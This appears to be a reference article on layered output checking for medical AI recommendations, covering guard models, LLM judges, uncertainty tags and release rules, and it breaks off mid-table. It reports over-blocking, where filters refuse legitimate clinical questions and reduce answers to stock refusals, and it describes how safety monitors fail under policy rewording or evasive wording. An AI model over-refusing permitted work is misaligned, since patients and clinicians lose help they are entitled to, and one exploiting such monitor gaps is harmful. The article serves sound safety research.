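# Layered safety filtering and output validation for high-risk AI recommendations

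## How a recommendation is checked before release

Layered output checking runs an AI system's recommendation through a series of tests before anyone can act on it. A recommendation is an output that tells someone what to do, such as which drug to take, how urgently to seek care or which command to run. Developers use layered checking in software that advises patients, in decision support for clinicians, and in agents that act for an operator or a customer, where a wrong recommendation can injure someone or do costly damage. The model that writes the recommendation is the generator, each test between the generator and the recipient is a layer, and the final choice about what to deliver is the release decision. Researchers have tested such pipelines mostly in medicine.

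Four kinds of layer are common in these systems. A policy filter checks whether the content breaks a written rule about what the system may say or do. An uncertainty tag is a label or number that shows how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. A semantic consistency check tests whether the answer keeps the same meaning when the model is sampled again or the question is reworded, whether its parts agree with each other, or whether it agrees with its sources. The fourth layer compares the recommendation with an upstream risk estimate, a score or category that another method produced beforehand, such as an early-warning score computed from a hospital patient's vital signs.

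The idea has several precursors. Online platforms were sorting posts into categories such as harassment and sexual content well before language models became common, and commercial filters for model outputs also use categories. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers of its Gemini models set a blocking threshold for each category of harm. Hospitals use a similar check in prescribing software, which compares a new order with the patient's medication list and raises an alert if two drugs interact. Prescribers override most of these alerts. Gomez‐Lumbreras, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Estimating the Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding*, criticize the alerts for considering only two drugs at a time, grading the danger in vague words such as "moderate" or "major" and ignoring the patient's other risk factors.

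This check most closely resembles a programmable guardrail. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. One early example is Meta's Llama Guard, a guard model, or a model trained or prompted to act as a policy filter. Another is Nvidia's toolkit for writing rules for a chatbot, which *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) presents as a supplement to the rules embedded in the model by training.

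### One recommendation, four layers

In this invented case, a 71-year-old woman has chronic kidney disease and takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, for an irregular heartbeat. She asks a health-advice system what to take for a sore knee. The generator recommends ibuprofen with food, at the lowest dose that works, for no more than ten days.

This is close to the general advice on the packet, but it is dangerous for her. The US FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, which covers the over-the-counter drug, lists being 60 or older and taking an anticoagulant among the factors that raise the risk of stomach bleeding. It also advises people with kidney disease to ask a doctor before taking it.

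The policy filter in this pipeline takes only the text of the answer as input. The ibuprofen answer passes because it contains no overdose, illegal substance or encouragement to avoid medical care. A stricter rule would reject the answer, but still without using any information about the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that interviews patients but may not give them "individualized medical advice", which covers any diagnosis or management plan tailored to the person. That rule would block the ibuprofen answer, but it would also block a recommendation of a safer painkiller. Some filters do take the patient into account, such as the medical guard model in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which checks whether a cited guideline applies to the patient's conditions.

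The uncertainty tag lists the recommendation's confidence as 94 percent. How far to trust that number depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers. Even with perfect calibration, about six of every hundred answers tagged at 94 percent would be wrong, and this patient's may be one of them.

For the consistency check, the pipeline asks the generator the same question ten times. All ten answers recommend ibuprofen or a closely related drug, so the recommendation passes again. This agreement shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct, because the generator could make the same error every time.

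That leaves the bleeding-risk estimate. The formula that Gomez‐Lumbreras and colleagues built for people on anticoagulants adds a fixed weight for each risk factor and turns the sum into a probability of gastrointestinal bleeding. For this patient, before any painkiller, the sum is:

log-odds = −4.67 + 0.691 (warfarin) + 0.916 (over 65) = −3.063

probability = e^(−3.063) / (1 + e^(−3.063)) ≈ 4.5%

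Ibuprofen adds 0.822 to the log-odds, which brings the sum to −2.241 and the probability to about 9.6 percent. Suppose the pipeline withholds any drug that would raise a patient's estimated probability above 5 percent (an invented limit). The recommendation then fails at the only one of the four layers whose result depends on her medication list.

The 9.6 percent figure should not be treated as a precise forecast. The formula has no term for kidney function and no time period attached, and Gomez‐Lumbreras and colleagues validated it by comparing it with older bleeding scores. One of those, HAS-BLED, is a points system. In *Risk of upper gastrointestinal bleeding in patients on oral anticoagulant*, a patient gets one point for being over 65, one for chronic kidney disease and one for using an antiplatelet drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen. Taking the ibuprofen would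 raise the woman's score from two to three, moving her from the moderate band to the high one. Either score would be enough to stop the ibuprofen, although HAS-BLED treats all such painkillers alike, while the newer formula has separate weights for individual painkillers.

If warfarin is missing from the record, perhaps because another clinic prescribed it and nobody copied the entry across, the generator writes the same answer and the first three layers still pass it. The bleeding formula covers only people on anticoagulants, so the pipeline never runs it, and the fourth layer has no estimate to compare. Unless its designers decided that a missing estimate should count as a failure, the fourth layer raises no flag, and the recommendation passes all four layers even though the woman's real risk of bleeding hasn't changed.

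A calculator with a wider scope would not necessarily help. In *Predicting risk of upper gastrointestinal bleed and intracranial bleed with anticoagulants*, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2014) designed QBleed, which covers people with and without anticoagulants and can take its inputs automatically from the general practitioner's records. Because the warfarin is missing from this patient's record, QBleed would return an estimate for a woman who takes no anticoagulant, with no sign that anything was missing. Extra layers that depend on the same record would miss the warfarin too. But her age and kidney disease are still on file, so a filter built from the two plainest warnings on the ibuprofen label would have caught the recommendation even without the warfarin entry.

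### Output checks and other safeguards

Output checking happens after the generator writes a recommendation and before anyone receives it. Developers combine it with safeguards at other points, and product descriptions often use the word "guardrails" for all of them.

Safety training comes first and changes the generator itself, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, so it affects every answer the model writes. Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) argue in *CareGuardAI* that this improves average behaviour but handles context-dependent risks badly, since advice that is harmless as general education can be unsafe for a particular patient. They add that repeated retraining after deployment is often impractical. An output check can be updated without changing the generator, and it can use facts about the case that did not exist when training ended. Written instructions to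 the model, such as "do not prescribe", also act on the generator. Google Cloud warns that a model may not follow them and recommends pairing them with filters that run independently of the model.

Input screening examines the request. In the warfarin case, a screen for harmful requests would classify the question about a knee as harmless. A more ambitious screen could prompt the patient for missing information. Nasarian and colleagues built a system that gives patients multiple-choice questions on topics such as pregnancy, symptom severity and medical history before the generator writes anything. A question about blood thinners at that point might have recovered the lost warfarin entry, which inspecting the finished answer could not do.

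Once recommendations are in use, staff monitor logs, complaints and injuries, and they may discover that the system keeps recommending ibuprofen to people on warfarin. This helps later patients but comes too late for the first one, so recommendations are also checked before release.

### What can happen to a recommendation

A layer's verdict does nothing until something acts on it. The release decision has six possible outcomes, shown here for the ibuprofen case.

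| Outcome | What the recipient gets | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The recommendation, unchanged | Take ibuprofen with food |
| Annotate | The recommendation with a warning or uncertainty tag | The same advice, plus a note about bleeding on warfarin |
| Repair | A corrected version | A new answer that rules out ibuprofen and explains why |
| Replace | A cautious substitute | Ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking any painkiller |
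| Escalate | An answer from a person, or one that a person has approved | A pharmacist reviews the case and replies |
| Block | No advice | A notice that the system cannot answer |

Escalation means sending the recommendation to a person instead of releasing it. Annotation is the mildest intervention and relies most on the recipient, who may not read the note or may not know that warfarin is the blood thinner it mentions.

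Software vendors divide the options differently. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the documentation for a widely used toolkit, lets a developer log a failed check and carry on, ask the model again with a note on what failed, correct the output in code, drop the offending field, withhold the output, or raise an exception. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lets a developer block the content and show a preset message, mask personal details, or record the detection without acting. Recording alone lets a developer count false alarms on real traffic before switching the filter on. Neither list includes escalation to a human reviewer, so a developer who wants it has to build it. Guardrails AI recommends exceptions for complicated applications partly because the surrounding program can then decide what to do based on which check failed.

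In medical systems, the choice of outcome strongly shapes the product. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes a tool that tests each answer against fixed safety rules before returning it to a clinician, rather than directly to the patient. Vedadi and colleagues' system routinely escalates cases to a physician. It drafts a diagnosis and a plan, and the physician edits and authorises the message or follows up with the patient directly.

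In Nasarian and colleagues' system, two evaluator models score each draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and the other for hallucination (unsupported or invented claims). If either score is above 2, the draft goes back to the generator with feedback. If it still fails after three revisions, the system blocks or escalates it. In their example, "take aspirin for your headache" scores 4 for clinical risk, and the generator replaces it with a non-prescriptive answer that encourages the patient to consult a clinician. The new answer is safer because it leaves out most of the advice, and a pipeline that revises every answer this way will look very safe but give patients little information.

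### The simplest release rule

The plainest formal version of a release decision uses one score and one threshold. Jamil, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support*, state it for a Turkish medical system that answers from retrieved hospital articles:

ŷ = y, if Safe(y, C) ≥ τ

ŷ = y_safe, if Safe(y, C) < τ

The function Safe scores the generator's answer, y, in light of the set of retrieved passages, C. If the score reaches τ, a threshold fixed in advance, the final output ŷ is y. Otherwise, it is y_safe, a revised or cautionary answer. In the diabetes app that uses the system, a clinician also reviews the response before it reaches the patient.

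The check depends almost entirely on the function Safe. Jamil and colleagues want it to cover whether the passages support the answer, whether the answer avoids unfounded diagnoses and doses, and whether it refers the patient to a professional when necessary. The function does not take the patient's medication list as an input, so the invented recommendation could score well if a passage endorses ibuprofen for sore knees. The rule also does not score the fallback answer, y_safe, so someone has to make sure in advance that it is safe for whoever receives it. "See your doctor this week" is a poor fallback for a patient with crushing chest pain, so the Turkish system prioritizes emergency guidance in such cases.

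A pipeline with several layers must combine their results before it can apply a rule like this. Nasarian and colleagues do this by requiring both of their scores to meet the threshold.

### Misses, false alarms and rare harms

Raising τ stops more harmful recommendations and more acceptable ones along with them. A harmful recommendation that a layer lets through is a miss. An acceptable one that the layer flags is a false alarm. Once someone, usually a panel of clinicians, has decided which recommendations in a test set are harmful, three ratios describe the layer:

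sensitivity = harmful flagged / (harmful flagged + misses)

specificity = acceptable passed / (acceptable passed + false alarms)

positive predictive value = harmful flagged / (harmful flagged + false alarms)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful recommendations that the layer catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable ones that it leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged recommendation is harmful, which is what someone reviewing flags needs to know. Unlike the other two, it depends directly on how common harmful recommendations are. If sensitivity is s, specificity is c and the share of recommendations that are harmful is p, then positive predictive value is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

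If a layer with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent checks 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are harmful, it flags 90 of the harmful ones and misses 10. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 acceptable ones, or 495 false alarms. Of the 585 flags, 90 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 15 percent. If only one recommendation in a thousand is harmful, that value drops below 2 percent, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

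Raising sensitivity barely increases the share of flags that are correct. A layer that caught all 100 harmful recommendations would still produce the same 495 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct at the original rate of harm, specificity would have to rise from 95 to about 99.1 percent, which would cut the false alarms from 495 to 90.

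## What a policy filter judges and what it misses

The policy filter in the warfarin case was correct under its rules to pass the ibuprofen answer, which broke none of them. Content violates policy when it does something a written rule forbids or omits something a rule requires. Such content may be neither false nor harmful, and content that follows every rule can still hurt someone, as the ibuprofen answer could.

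An answer that gives a patient the correct dose of the correct drug is still a violation if the system has no authority to prescribe. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* gives the example of advice to call a clinical study "quality improvement" to avoid ethics review, which may contain no false statement but breaks research rules. The report also describes a factual error in an answer that recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL, and cites a US guideline that excludes levels above 190. The citation is wrong, but the drug may still suit the patient.

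The LingSante team defines the task of a guard model as a function of three inputs:

(ŷ, ẑ) = G(r, c, s)

The response is r, the context (such as the patient's history) is c, and the scope s specifies the area of risk and the applicable criteria. The guard model G returns a label ŷ, which is 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, and a reason ẑ. Changing s can change the label, because an answer may meet the criteria for medical safety but fail those for privacy. Under this definition, the correct label is unsafe if missing or conflicting information leaves a serious concern open. An empty medication list would therefore count against the ibuprofen recommendation, but a list that omitted only the warfarin would look complete.

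A developer could add a rule against recommending anti-inflammatory painkillers to people on anticoagulants, so that the answer that endangers the woman on warfarin would count as a violation. The filter could apply that rule only if it received her medication list as well as the answer.

### Pattern rules, guard models and judges

Filters apply written rules in three main ways. In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) tested all three at Google Cloud, partly on a policy for an invented clinic's messaging assistant. The policy bans messages that reveal patient identifiers, diagnose, prescribe, exceed a fifth-grade reading level, or endorse a patient's insults about the clinic.

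A pattern rule flags any text containing an arrangement of characters that the developer has specified, such as the three digits, hyphen, two digits, hyphen and four digits of a US social security number. Broyde and Joshi ran a set of these rules on 1,664 clinical queries, half of which contained patient identifiers. The rules wrongly flagged one of the 832 clean queries and, based on the reported accuracy of 98.5 percent, missed about 24 of the 832 queries with identifiers. Each check took 0.05 milliseconds. An LLM judge was 99.6 percent accurate but took about a second per query.

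Patterns work well for identifiers, which have regular formats, but bad advice has no regular format to match. A pattern that matches the word "ibuprofen" will flag "do not take ibuprofen" along with "take ibuprofen".

A trained guard model learns the rule from examples. The developer collects texts that people or other models have labelled as compliant or violating, and training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. In use, the model converts a new text into a list of numbers and computes from them a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of a violation. The filter then applies a threshold T:

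flag the text if P(violation | text) ≥ T

Raising T lets more through because this score measures danger. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect in Jamil and colleagues' release rule, which uses a safety score. Changing the policy usually means collecting new examples and retraining.

An LLM judge needs no training examples. The developer prompts a general language model with the written policy and the content to check, and the model returns a verdict. Editing the policy changes the filter immediately, but each check requires a call to a large model, and the verdict is often only "safe" or "unsafe", with no score for setting a threshold.

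A guard model small enough to run on the clinic's own server did about as well as the judge on 1,000 texts written for the invented clinic, half of them violations. With T at 0.5, the guard model caught 97.8 percent of the violations, flagged none of the 500 compliant texts, and took 39 milliseconds per check. The judge, a small Gemini model, caught 98.6 percent, flagged one compliant text, and took 569 milliseconds. The guard model was better at spotting diagnoses and prescriptions (99.3 against 96.7 percent) and worse at spotting text that was too hard to read (93.3 against 98.7 percent).

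These scores probably overstate how well both filters work, because a language model wrote the texts, each violating text broke exactly one rule, and clinicians did not review the full set. Broyde and Joshi also found that some filters depended heavily on telltale words. They built a set of harmful and harmless medical requests that excluded words such as "without", "bypass" and "safely". Before any fine-tuning on policy examples, the encoder behind the guard model caught 78.7 percent of harmful requests on an ordinary set, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless ones. It caught 52.5 percent on the restricted set. The judge's reported accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that the share of harmful requests it caught also fell, from 93 percent to about 82 percent on the restricted set.

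### When someone rewords the policy

An LLM judge takes its standard from the text of the policy, so two policies that mean the same thing should produce the same verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether they do. The study covered the safety of AI agents in general and did not focus on medicine. Each judge received a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, and returned "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers kept the record fixed and changed only the policy.

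Some rewordings kept the policy's meaning but changed the sentence structure, swapped phrases of equal force ("must not" for "is prohibited from"), or moved exceptions from individual clauses into a section at the front. Three annotators all had to agree that the new version had the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default decision and risk threshold as the old one. Other versions deliberately turned a strict policy into a lenient one that covered the same risks.

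Judges sometimes reverse themselves even on identical input, so Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and subtracted that noise:

excess change = share of verdicts changed by rewording − share changed on identical reruns

The table gives the results as percentages of verdicts. The first four judges are small, cheap models of the kind developers use for automated checking, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a frontier-scale model.

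| Judge | Changed on identical reruns | Excess change, all equivalent rewordings | Excess change, exceptions moved | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

All five judges clearly responded to the content of the policy. When it became more lenient, all but one of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe. But when the policy was rewritten with the same meaning, three of the small judges also changed their verdicts significantly more often than random variation between reruns would explain. The largest effect was on Gemini 3 Flash, where new sentence structure alone changed 10.4 percent of verdicts beyond that variation.

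Some of these changes were on easy cases. In one, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge wrongly called this unsafe under the original policy, and did so again on every rerun. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed the verdict to safe, even though none of them applied. Among the four small judges, 18 to 43 percent of all changed verdicts came from rewordings with the same meaning on cases where the human labels were unambiguous.

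GPT-5.6 Sol did better, changing its verdicts no more often after an equivalent rewording than on an identical rerun. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile because 31 percent of its changes were on clear cases, but run-to-run noise explains those changes at least as well as the rewording does. A hospital that uses a stronger judge may therefore face less risk from editing its policy, but the judge would still reverse about one verdict in sixteen when rerun on the same input.

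Gemini 3 Flash often returned a verdict that the software could not read, and counting each of those as a changed verdict raises its excess from 7.6 to 26.6 percent. A pipeline therefore needs a rule for unreadable verdicts, and treating them as passes would be dangerous. When the researchers repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the smallest excess among the small judges to the largest. Stability results for one policy don't carry over to another, so the owner of a policy should rerun a fixed set of cases after each edit, even a cosmetic one.

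### Dangerous queries and ordinary clinical ones

A filter that blocks too much can score well if the test contains only harmful content. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, avoided this by testing filters on both harmful and benign queries. Their benchmark, MedHarm, has 1,100 high-risk medical queries spread evenly over ten categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to pregnant women. Language models drafted the queries, and people with medical training discarded or rewrote them. The benign queries were 1,000 clinical questions from a collection based on the US medical licensing exam.

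Li and colleagues tested three open guard models and OpenAI's moderation service. Llama Guard flags a query by writing the word "unsafe", while Google's ShieldGemma gives a probability that the query breaks the policy. Li and colleagues blocked queries for which that probability was above 0.5. All four filters screened only the queries, before any model had answered them, so the figures below don't measure how well the same filters would check a finished recommendation.

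| Filter | Harmful queries caught | Benign questions blocked | Correct flags if 1 query in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 97.5% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 98.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% | 18.7% |

The last column shows positive predictive value, assuming that 1,000 out of a million queries are harmful. Llama Guard would catch 986 of the harmful queries and also block 7.4 percent of the 999,000 benign ones, or 73,926. About one in 76 of its 74,912 flags would be correct. Nearly one in five of the flags from OpenAI's service would be correct, but the service would let 540 harmful queries through.

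Some of these inputs are uncertain. Li and colleagues' own counts of blocked queries imply catch rates of 96.6 percent for Granite Guardian and 94.9 percent for ShieldGemma, and an appendix gives ShieldGemma a false-block rate of only 1.3 percent. With that lower rate, about 7 percent of its flags would be correct. The figure for OpenAI's service depends on two blocked questions out of 1,000, and a third blocked question would have lowered its share of correct flags from 18.7 to about 13 percent. Exam questions also differ from what patients type. Even with these uncertainties, most flags from each filter are false alarms when harmful queries are rare.

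Blocking acceptable content in this way is called over-blocking, and in medicine it can affect the people with the best reasons to ask. Llama Guard blocked a question about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients, and another about how intensive-care staff can prevent two sedating drugs from suppressing a patient's breathing. It also passed some requests for help with drugging or killing someone. Harmful and legitimate questions share much of their vocabulary, including drug names, doses and loss of consciousness, so the words alone don't reliably distinguish them. Requests written to evade a filter are even harder to classify, and results on ordinary wording don't guarantee that the filter will catch them.

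Li and colleagues then placed the filters in front of several language models and used GPT-5 mini to grade the responses. On the harmful queries, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave unsafe responses 38.9 percent of the time without a filter, 0.1 percent with Llama Guard, and 22.9 percent with OpenAI's service. For OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, the rate fell from 61.8 percent to 0.1 percent with Llama Guard and 34.0 percent with OpenAI's service. Even a crude query filter prevents many unsafe responses from models that answer dangerous questions this often.

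The same filter can prevent few unsafe responses when the model already handles such queries well. Without a filter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to only 1.6 percent of the queries. Llama Guard cut this to 0.1 percent, or about 16 fewer unsafe responses out of 1,100, though a difference this small is uncertain because the grader disagreed with human labels on 9 percent of a sample. The filter also lowered the score for safe helpfulness from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. This score measures whether a response withholds the dangerous details and still offers useful guidance, such as where to get help. The unfiltered model usually wrote such responses, but with the filter almost every user got a stock refusal, which scores zero.

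The collapse largely resulted from what the system did after the filter flagged a query. Llama Guard let through 1.4 percent of the queries, and a helpfulness score of 1.3 is about what the model would earn by answering only those in its usual way. A pipeline that replaced the stock refusal with a written safe response would keep much of the helpfulness and still withhold the harmful details. A refusal with no emergency advice can itself endanger someone asking about an overdose, and counts of unsafe responses do not include that harm.

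### The same prescription for different patients

All of these filters receive only the text, not the patient's record, so they must make the same decision about the same text regardless of who will read it. If safety depends on who follows the advice, better training cannot remove this limit. When a recommendation would harm a share q of its recipients, passing it is wrong for that share and blocking it is wrong for the remaining 1 − q. If ibuprofen is dangerous for 5 in every 100 people who ask about a sore knee, a text-only filter can either let the recommendation through to all 5 or block it for the other 95.

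*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters for prescriptions. Its 5,001 scenarios cover 87 common drugs. Each scenario describes an invented patient and a proposed prescription, including the diagnosis, dose and duration. The patient's profile has 20 fields, including age, weight, allergies, chronic conditions, kidney and liver function, current medicines and food eaten in the past day. The filter has to classify the prescription as safe or unsafe and mark which of 17 kinds of risk apply, such as bleeding, drug interaction or kidney impairment. A prescription is safe only if none apply.

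Claude wrote the scenarios from drug reference pages. About half of the safe ones were near-misses, such as a patient with kidney disease too mild to affect the dose, so that a model could not succeed by treating every abnormality as a danger. Five medical students labelled 507 scenarios without seeing the official labels, then reviewed those labels. Their agreement on the verdicts was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The test set had 379 unsafe and 350 safe prescriptions, covering 11 drugs that did not appear in the training data.

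Without further training, some guard models were useless because they missed almost every unsafe prescription, and others because they flagged most of the safe ones. Llama Guard 7B caught 0.3 percent of the unsafe prescriptions and WildGuard 0.5 percent, and neither flagged any safe ones. Llama Guard 2 caught 97.4 percent but also flagged 80.3 percent of the safe ones, and ShieldGemma 9B caught 93.4 percent but flagged 60.9 percent. Other models fell between these extremes. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 86.5 percent and flagged 28.0 percent of safe prescriptions, and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, caught 92.3 percent and flagged 38.6 percent.

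When the researchers blanked out the profile, the accuracy of the four untrained models they tested this way changed by less than two percentage points. They conclude that untrained models barely use patient details, but this may be too strong because each case also included a short narrative that could contain the deciding fact. One narrative describes a 72-year-old man on warfarin who also takes aspirin. When the researchers removed every mention of the patient, the smaller Qwen3Guard caught only 46.2 percent of unsafe prescriptions, down from 70.7 percent. It had evidently been using some patient information, though perhaps little of it from the profile.

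The clearest evidence comes from Khosravi and colleagues, who trained six models twice, once with the patient's details and once without, keeping the method and the amount of training the same. The versions with patient details were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate, and their false-alarm rates were 12 to 40 points lower. The versions without them still caught most unsafe prescriptions, but did so by flagging many safe ones as well. The comparison may exaggerate the gain somewhat, because the researchers trained both versions to reproduce explanations that mentioned patient facts, which was impossible for the versions that never received those facts.

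Some risks did show up in the prescription alone. The researchers scored each kind of risk with F1, a measure that penalises misses and false alarms together:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + misses + false alarms)

Without patient details, models still scored 85 to 95 out of 100 on pregnancy and breastfeeding, presumably because the diagnosis or the drug often indicated the risk. Scores fell from above 80 to between 47 and 61 on drug interactions, from between 43 and 51 to between 19 and 32 on allergies, and to zero on tobacco and caffeine. A text-only filter can catch a drug that is risky for nearly everyone who would receive it, but it is unlikely to catch a conflict with an allergy recorded only in the chart.

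Training with the profile left many models too quick to flag any patient with a complicated history. One remedy was to have the model write out its own check of the patient against each kind of risk before giving a verdict. This reduced a small Qwen model's false alarms from 24.6 to 17.1 percent, with almost no loss of sensitivity. Neither putting the same check in the prompt for the model to read nor extra ordinary training had this effect. A larger Qwen model trained to write the check did best, catching 96.0 percent of unsafe prescriptions and flagging 7.2 percent of safe ones. Rewarding models for naming the right risks lowered false alarms on some models but raised them on others, including the small ShieldGemma, where they rose from 15.4 to 40.1 percent.

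These gains did not carry over to real patients. Khosravi and colleagues tested several of the trained models on 1,618 cases from US drug-safety reports, a national health survey and hospital records, using fixed clinical rules to decide which prescriptions were unsafe. The models wrongly flagged 71 to 98 percent of the safe cases, depending on the model and the source. Before training, Qwen3Guard 8B had flagged 43 to 55 percent of the same safe cases, so training made its over-blocking much worse on real records. However, the trained models usually named the right hazard, which the untrained Qwen models rarely did.

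The researchers suggest that the tidy invented profiles taught the models to treat detail about a patient as a sign of risk. They also regard the false-alarm rates as upper limits, because the fixed rules could have missed some real dangers. Even so, a filter that flags most safe prescriptions is of little use in a clinic. The benchmark shows that many prescriptions can't be judged without patient information, but the results on real records show that a model can receive this information, train on thousands of examples and still use it badly.

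### Guard models built for medicine

The strongest recent results for a purpose-built medical filter come from the LingSante team. They trained one guard model to judge medical safety, compliance and ethics, and to do specialist tasks such as checking calculations, applying written rules and finding the sentence that contains an error. Their test set, MedGuardBench, is unrelated to Khosravi and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. It contains 7,294 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer for the same case. Physicians who checked 500 examples from each of the three areas agreed with 96 to 99 percent of the labels.

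The largest LingSante model, with 27 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 87.4 across the 11 parts of the test. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 80.3, although neither is a dedicated medical filter. On the eight text-only parts, the LingSante model, which has medical training, scored 86.5, while the general guard models, Llama Guard 3 and two versions of Qwen3Guard, scored between 53 and 56. A much smaller LingSante model, with 4 billion parameters, kept most of this advantage with a score of 80.4.

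The comparison favours LingSante in some respects. The same team built the model and the test, and could not fully check for overlap between the test and each model's training data. On one part of the test, the trained models and some of the older baselines answered different subsets of the questions. These problems are unlikely to explain the 30-point gap over the general guard models, but they could explain the 2.6-point lead over Claude Fable 5.

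The average also hides two weak spots. The 27-billion-parameter model scored only 59.1 on drug interactions and 63.1 on contraindications, where a patient's condition rules out a drug. The general guard models scored about 50 on both, roughly the same as random guessing. In these tasks, the patient's story is the same for the safe and the unsafe answer and only the proposed drug differs, so a filter can't rely on alarming language in the story. It has to work out whether the drug is dangerous for that patient, as it would for the woman on warfarin.

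No model in the comparison scored above 66.7 on either task. Under the standard F1 formula, a filter that flagged every answer would score 66.7 on a test where half the answers were unsafe.

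## What an uncertainty tag says

A guard model's score estimates the probability of one defined event, a violation of the policy. An uncertainty tag is also a probability, but developers often don't specify which event or claim it refers to. The 94 percent on the ibuprofen recommendation could be the probability that a fact is true, such as that ibuprofen relieves knee pain. It could refer to the patient's situation, such as the probability that her medication list is complete. It could be the probability that taking ibuprofen is the right action for her. Or it could describe the model's reliability, meaning that 94 percent of the answers it gives with this much confidence are correct.

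These can differ widely in a single case. Ibuprofen would almost certainly relieve the knee pain of a woman with kidney disease who takes warfarin, but it is a poor choice for her, and her medication list may have a gap. The generator may still be right 94 percent of the time on questions like hers. A pharmacist who took that figure for the chance that ibuprofen is safe for her would be badly misled. The right action also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If chest pain has a 95 percent chance of being a pulled muscle, the remaining 5 percent may still justify an ambulance.

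Uncertainty also has different causes, which call for different remedies. *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (Guo, Tsai and Lin, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty caused by a question's wording, its ambiguity, missing knowledge, and mistakes made while writing the answer. In its method, a model paraphrases the question, clarifies it, answers it and checks the answer, and the changes at each step are measured. On three sets of general questions, the spread of the checked answers was a good indicator of which questions the models often got wrong, but the measure of ambiguity did no better than chance. The questions were short and clear, so there was little ambiguity to find. A patient who writes "my knee is bad again" leaves out much more, and a system would do better to ask her for details than to look up another guideline.

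### How a tag is computed from one answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score z for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j / τ)

On a multiple-choice question, the tag can be the probability of the chosen option. These probabilities are often too extreme at a temperature (τ) of 1, so developers fit a higher τ on questions with known answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted a τ of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 1,000 factual questions. At that value, an option that scores 4 points above its only rival has a probability of 73 percent, compared with 98 percent at τ = 1.

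Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a recommendation is written in full sentences. The model splits probability between "Take ibuprofen" and "ibuprofen should help" even though they give the same advice, so a low probability may reflect only uncertainty about wording. Semantic entropy methods sample several answers and group them by meaning to avoid this problem.

Stated confidence is simpler to obtain because the developer asks the model for a number. This works with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities. However, the number is generated text and can change with the prompt. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads the probability of the "true" option.

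The third method uses the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a question. A developer records these for questions whose outcomes are known and trains a small classifier to predict the outcome. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, did this with ten open models, using only the components that most affected whether a model answered or declined. Their classifier was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own preferences at deciding when to answer, and it wrongly declined 2.5 times less often. However, it learned to recognise questions that have no available answer, which is different from recognising wrong answers to answerable questions. A hospital could use this method on a commercial model only if the vendor provided access to the internal states.

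### Calibration error and the risk-coverage curve

To measure how far a model is from perfect calibration, researchers sort its n answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, acc_m is the share of them that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

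The risk-coverage curve describes what happens when a pipeline releases only the answers with a confidence of at least t:

coverage(t) = answers released / all answers

risk(t) = wrong answers released / answers released

The curve plots risk against coverage for every value of t. The table shows both measures for 100 invented answers. In each row, the last two columns show the result of releasing the answers in that row and every row above it.

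| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap in points | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 (90%) | 5 | 40% | 10.0% |
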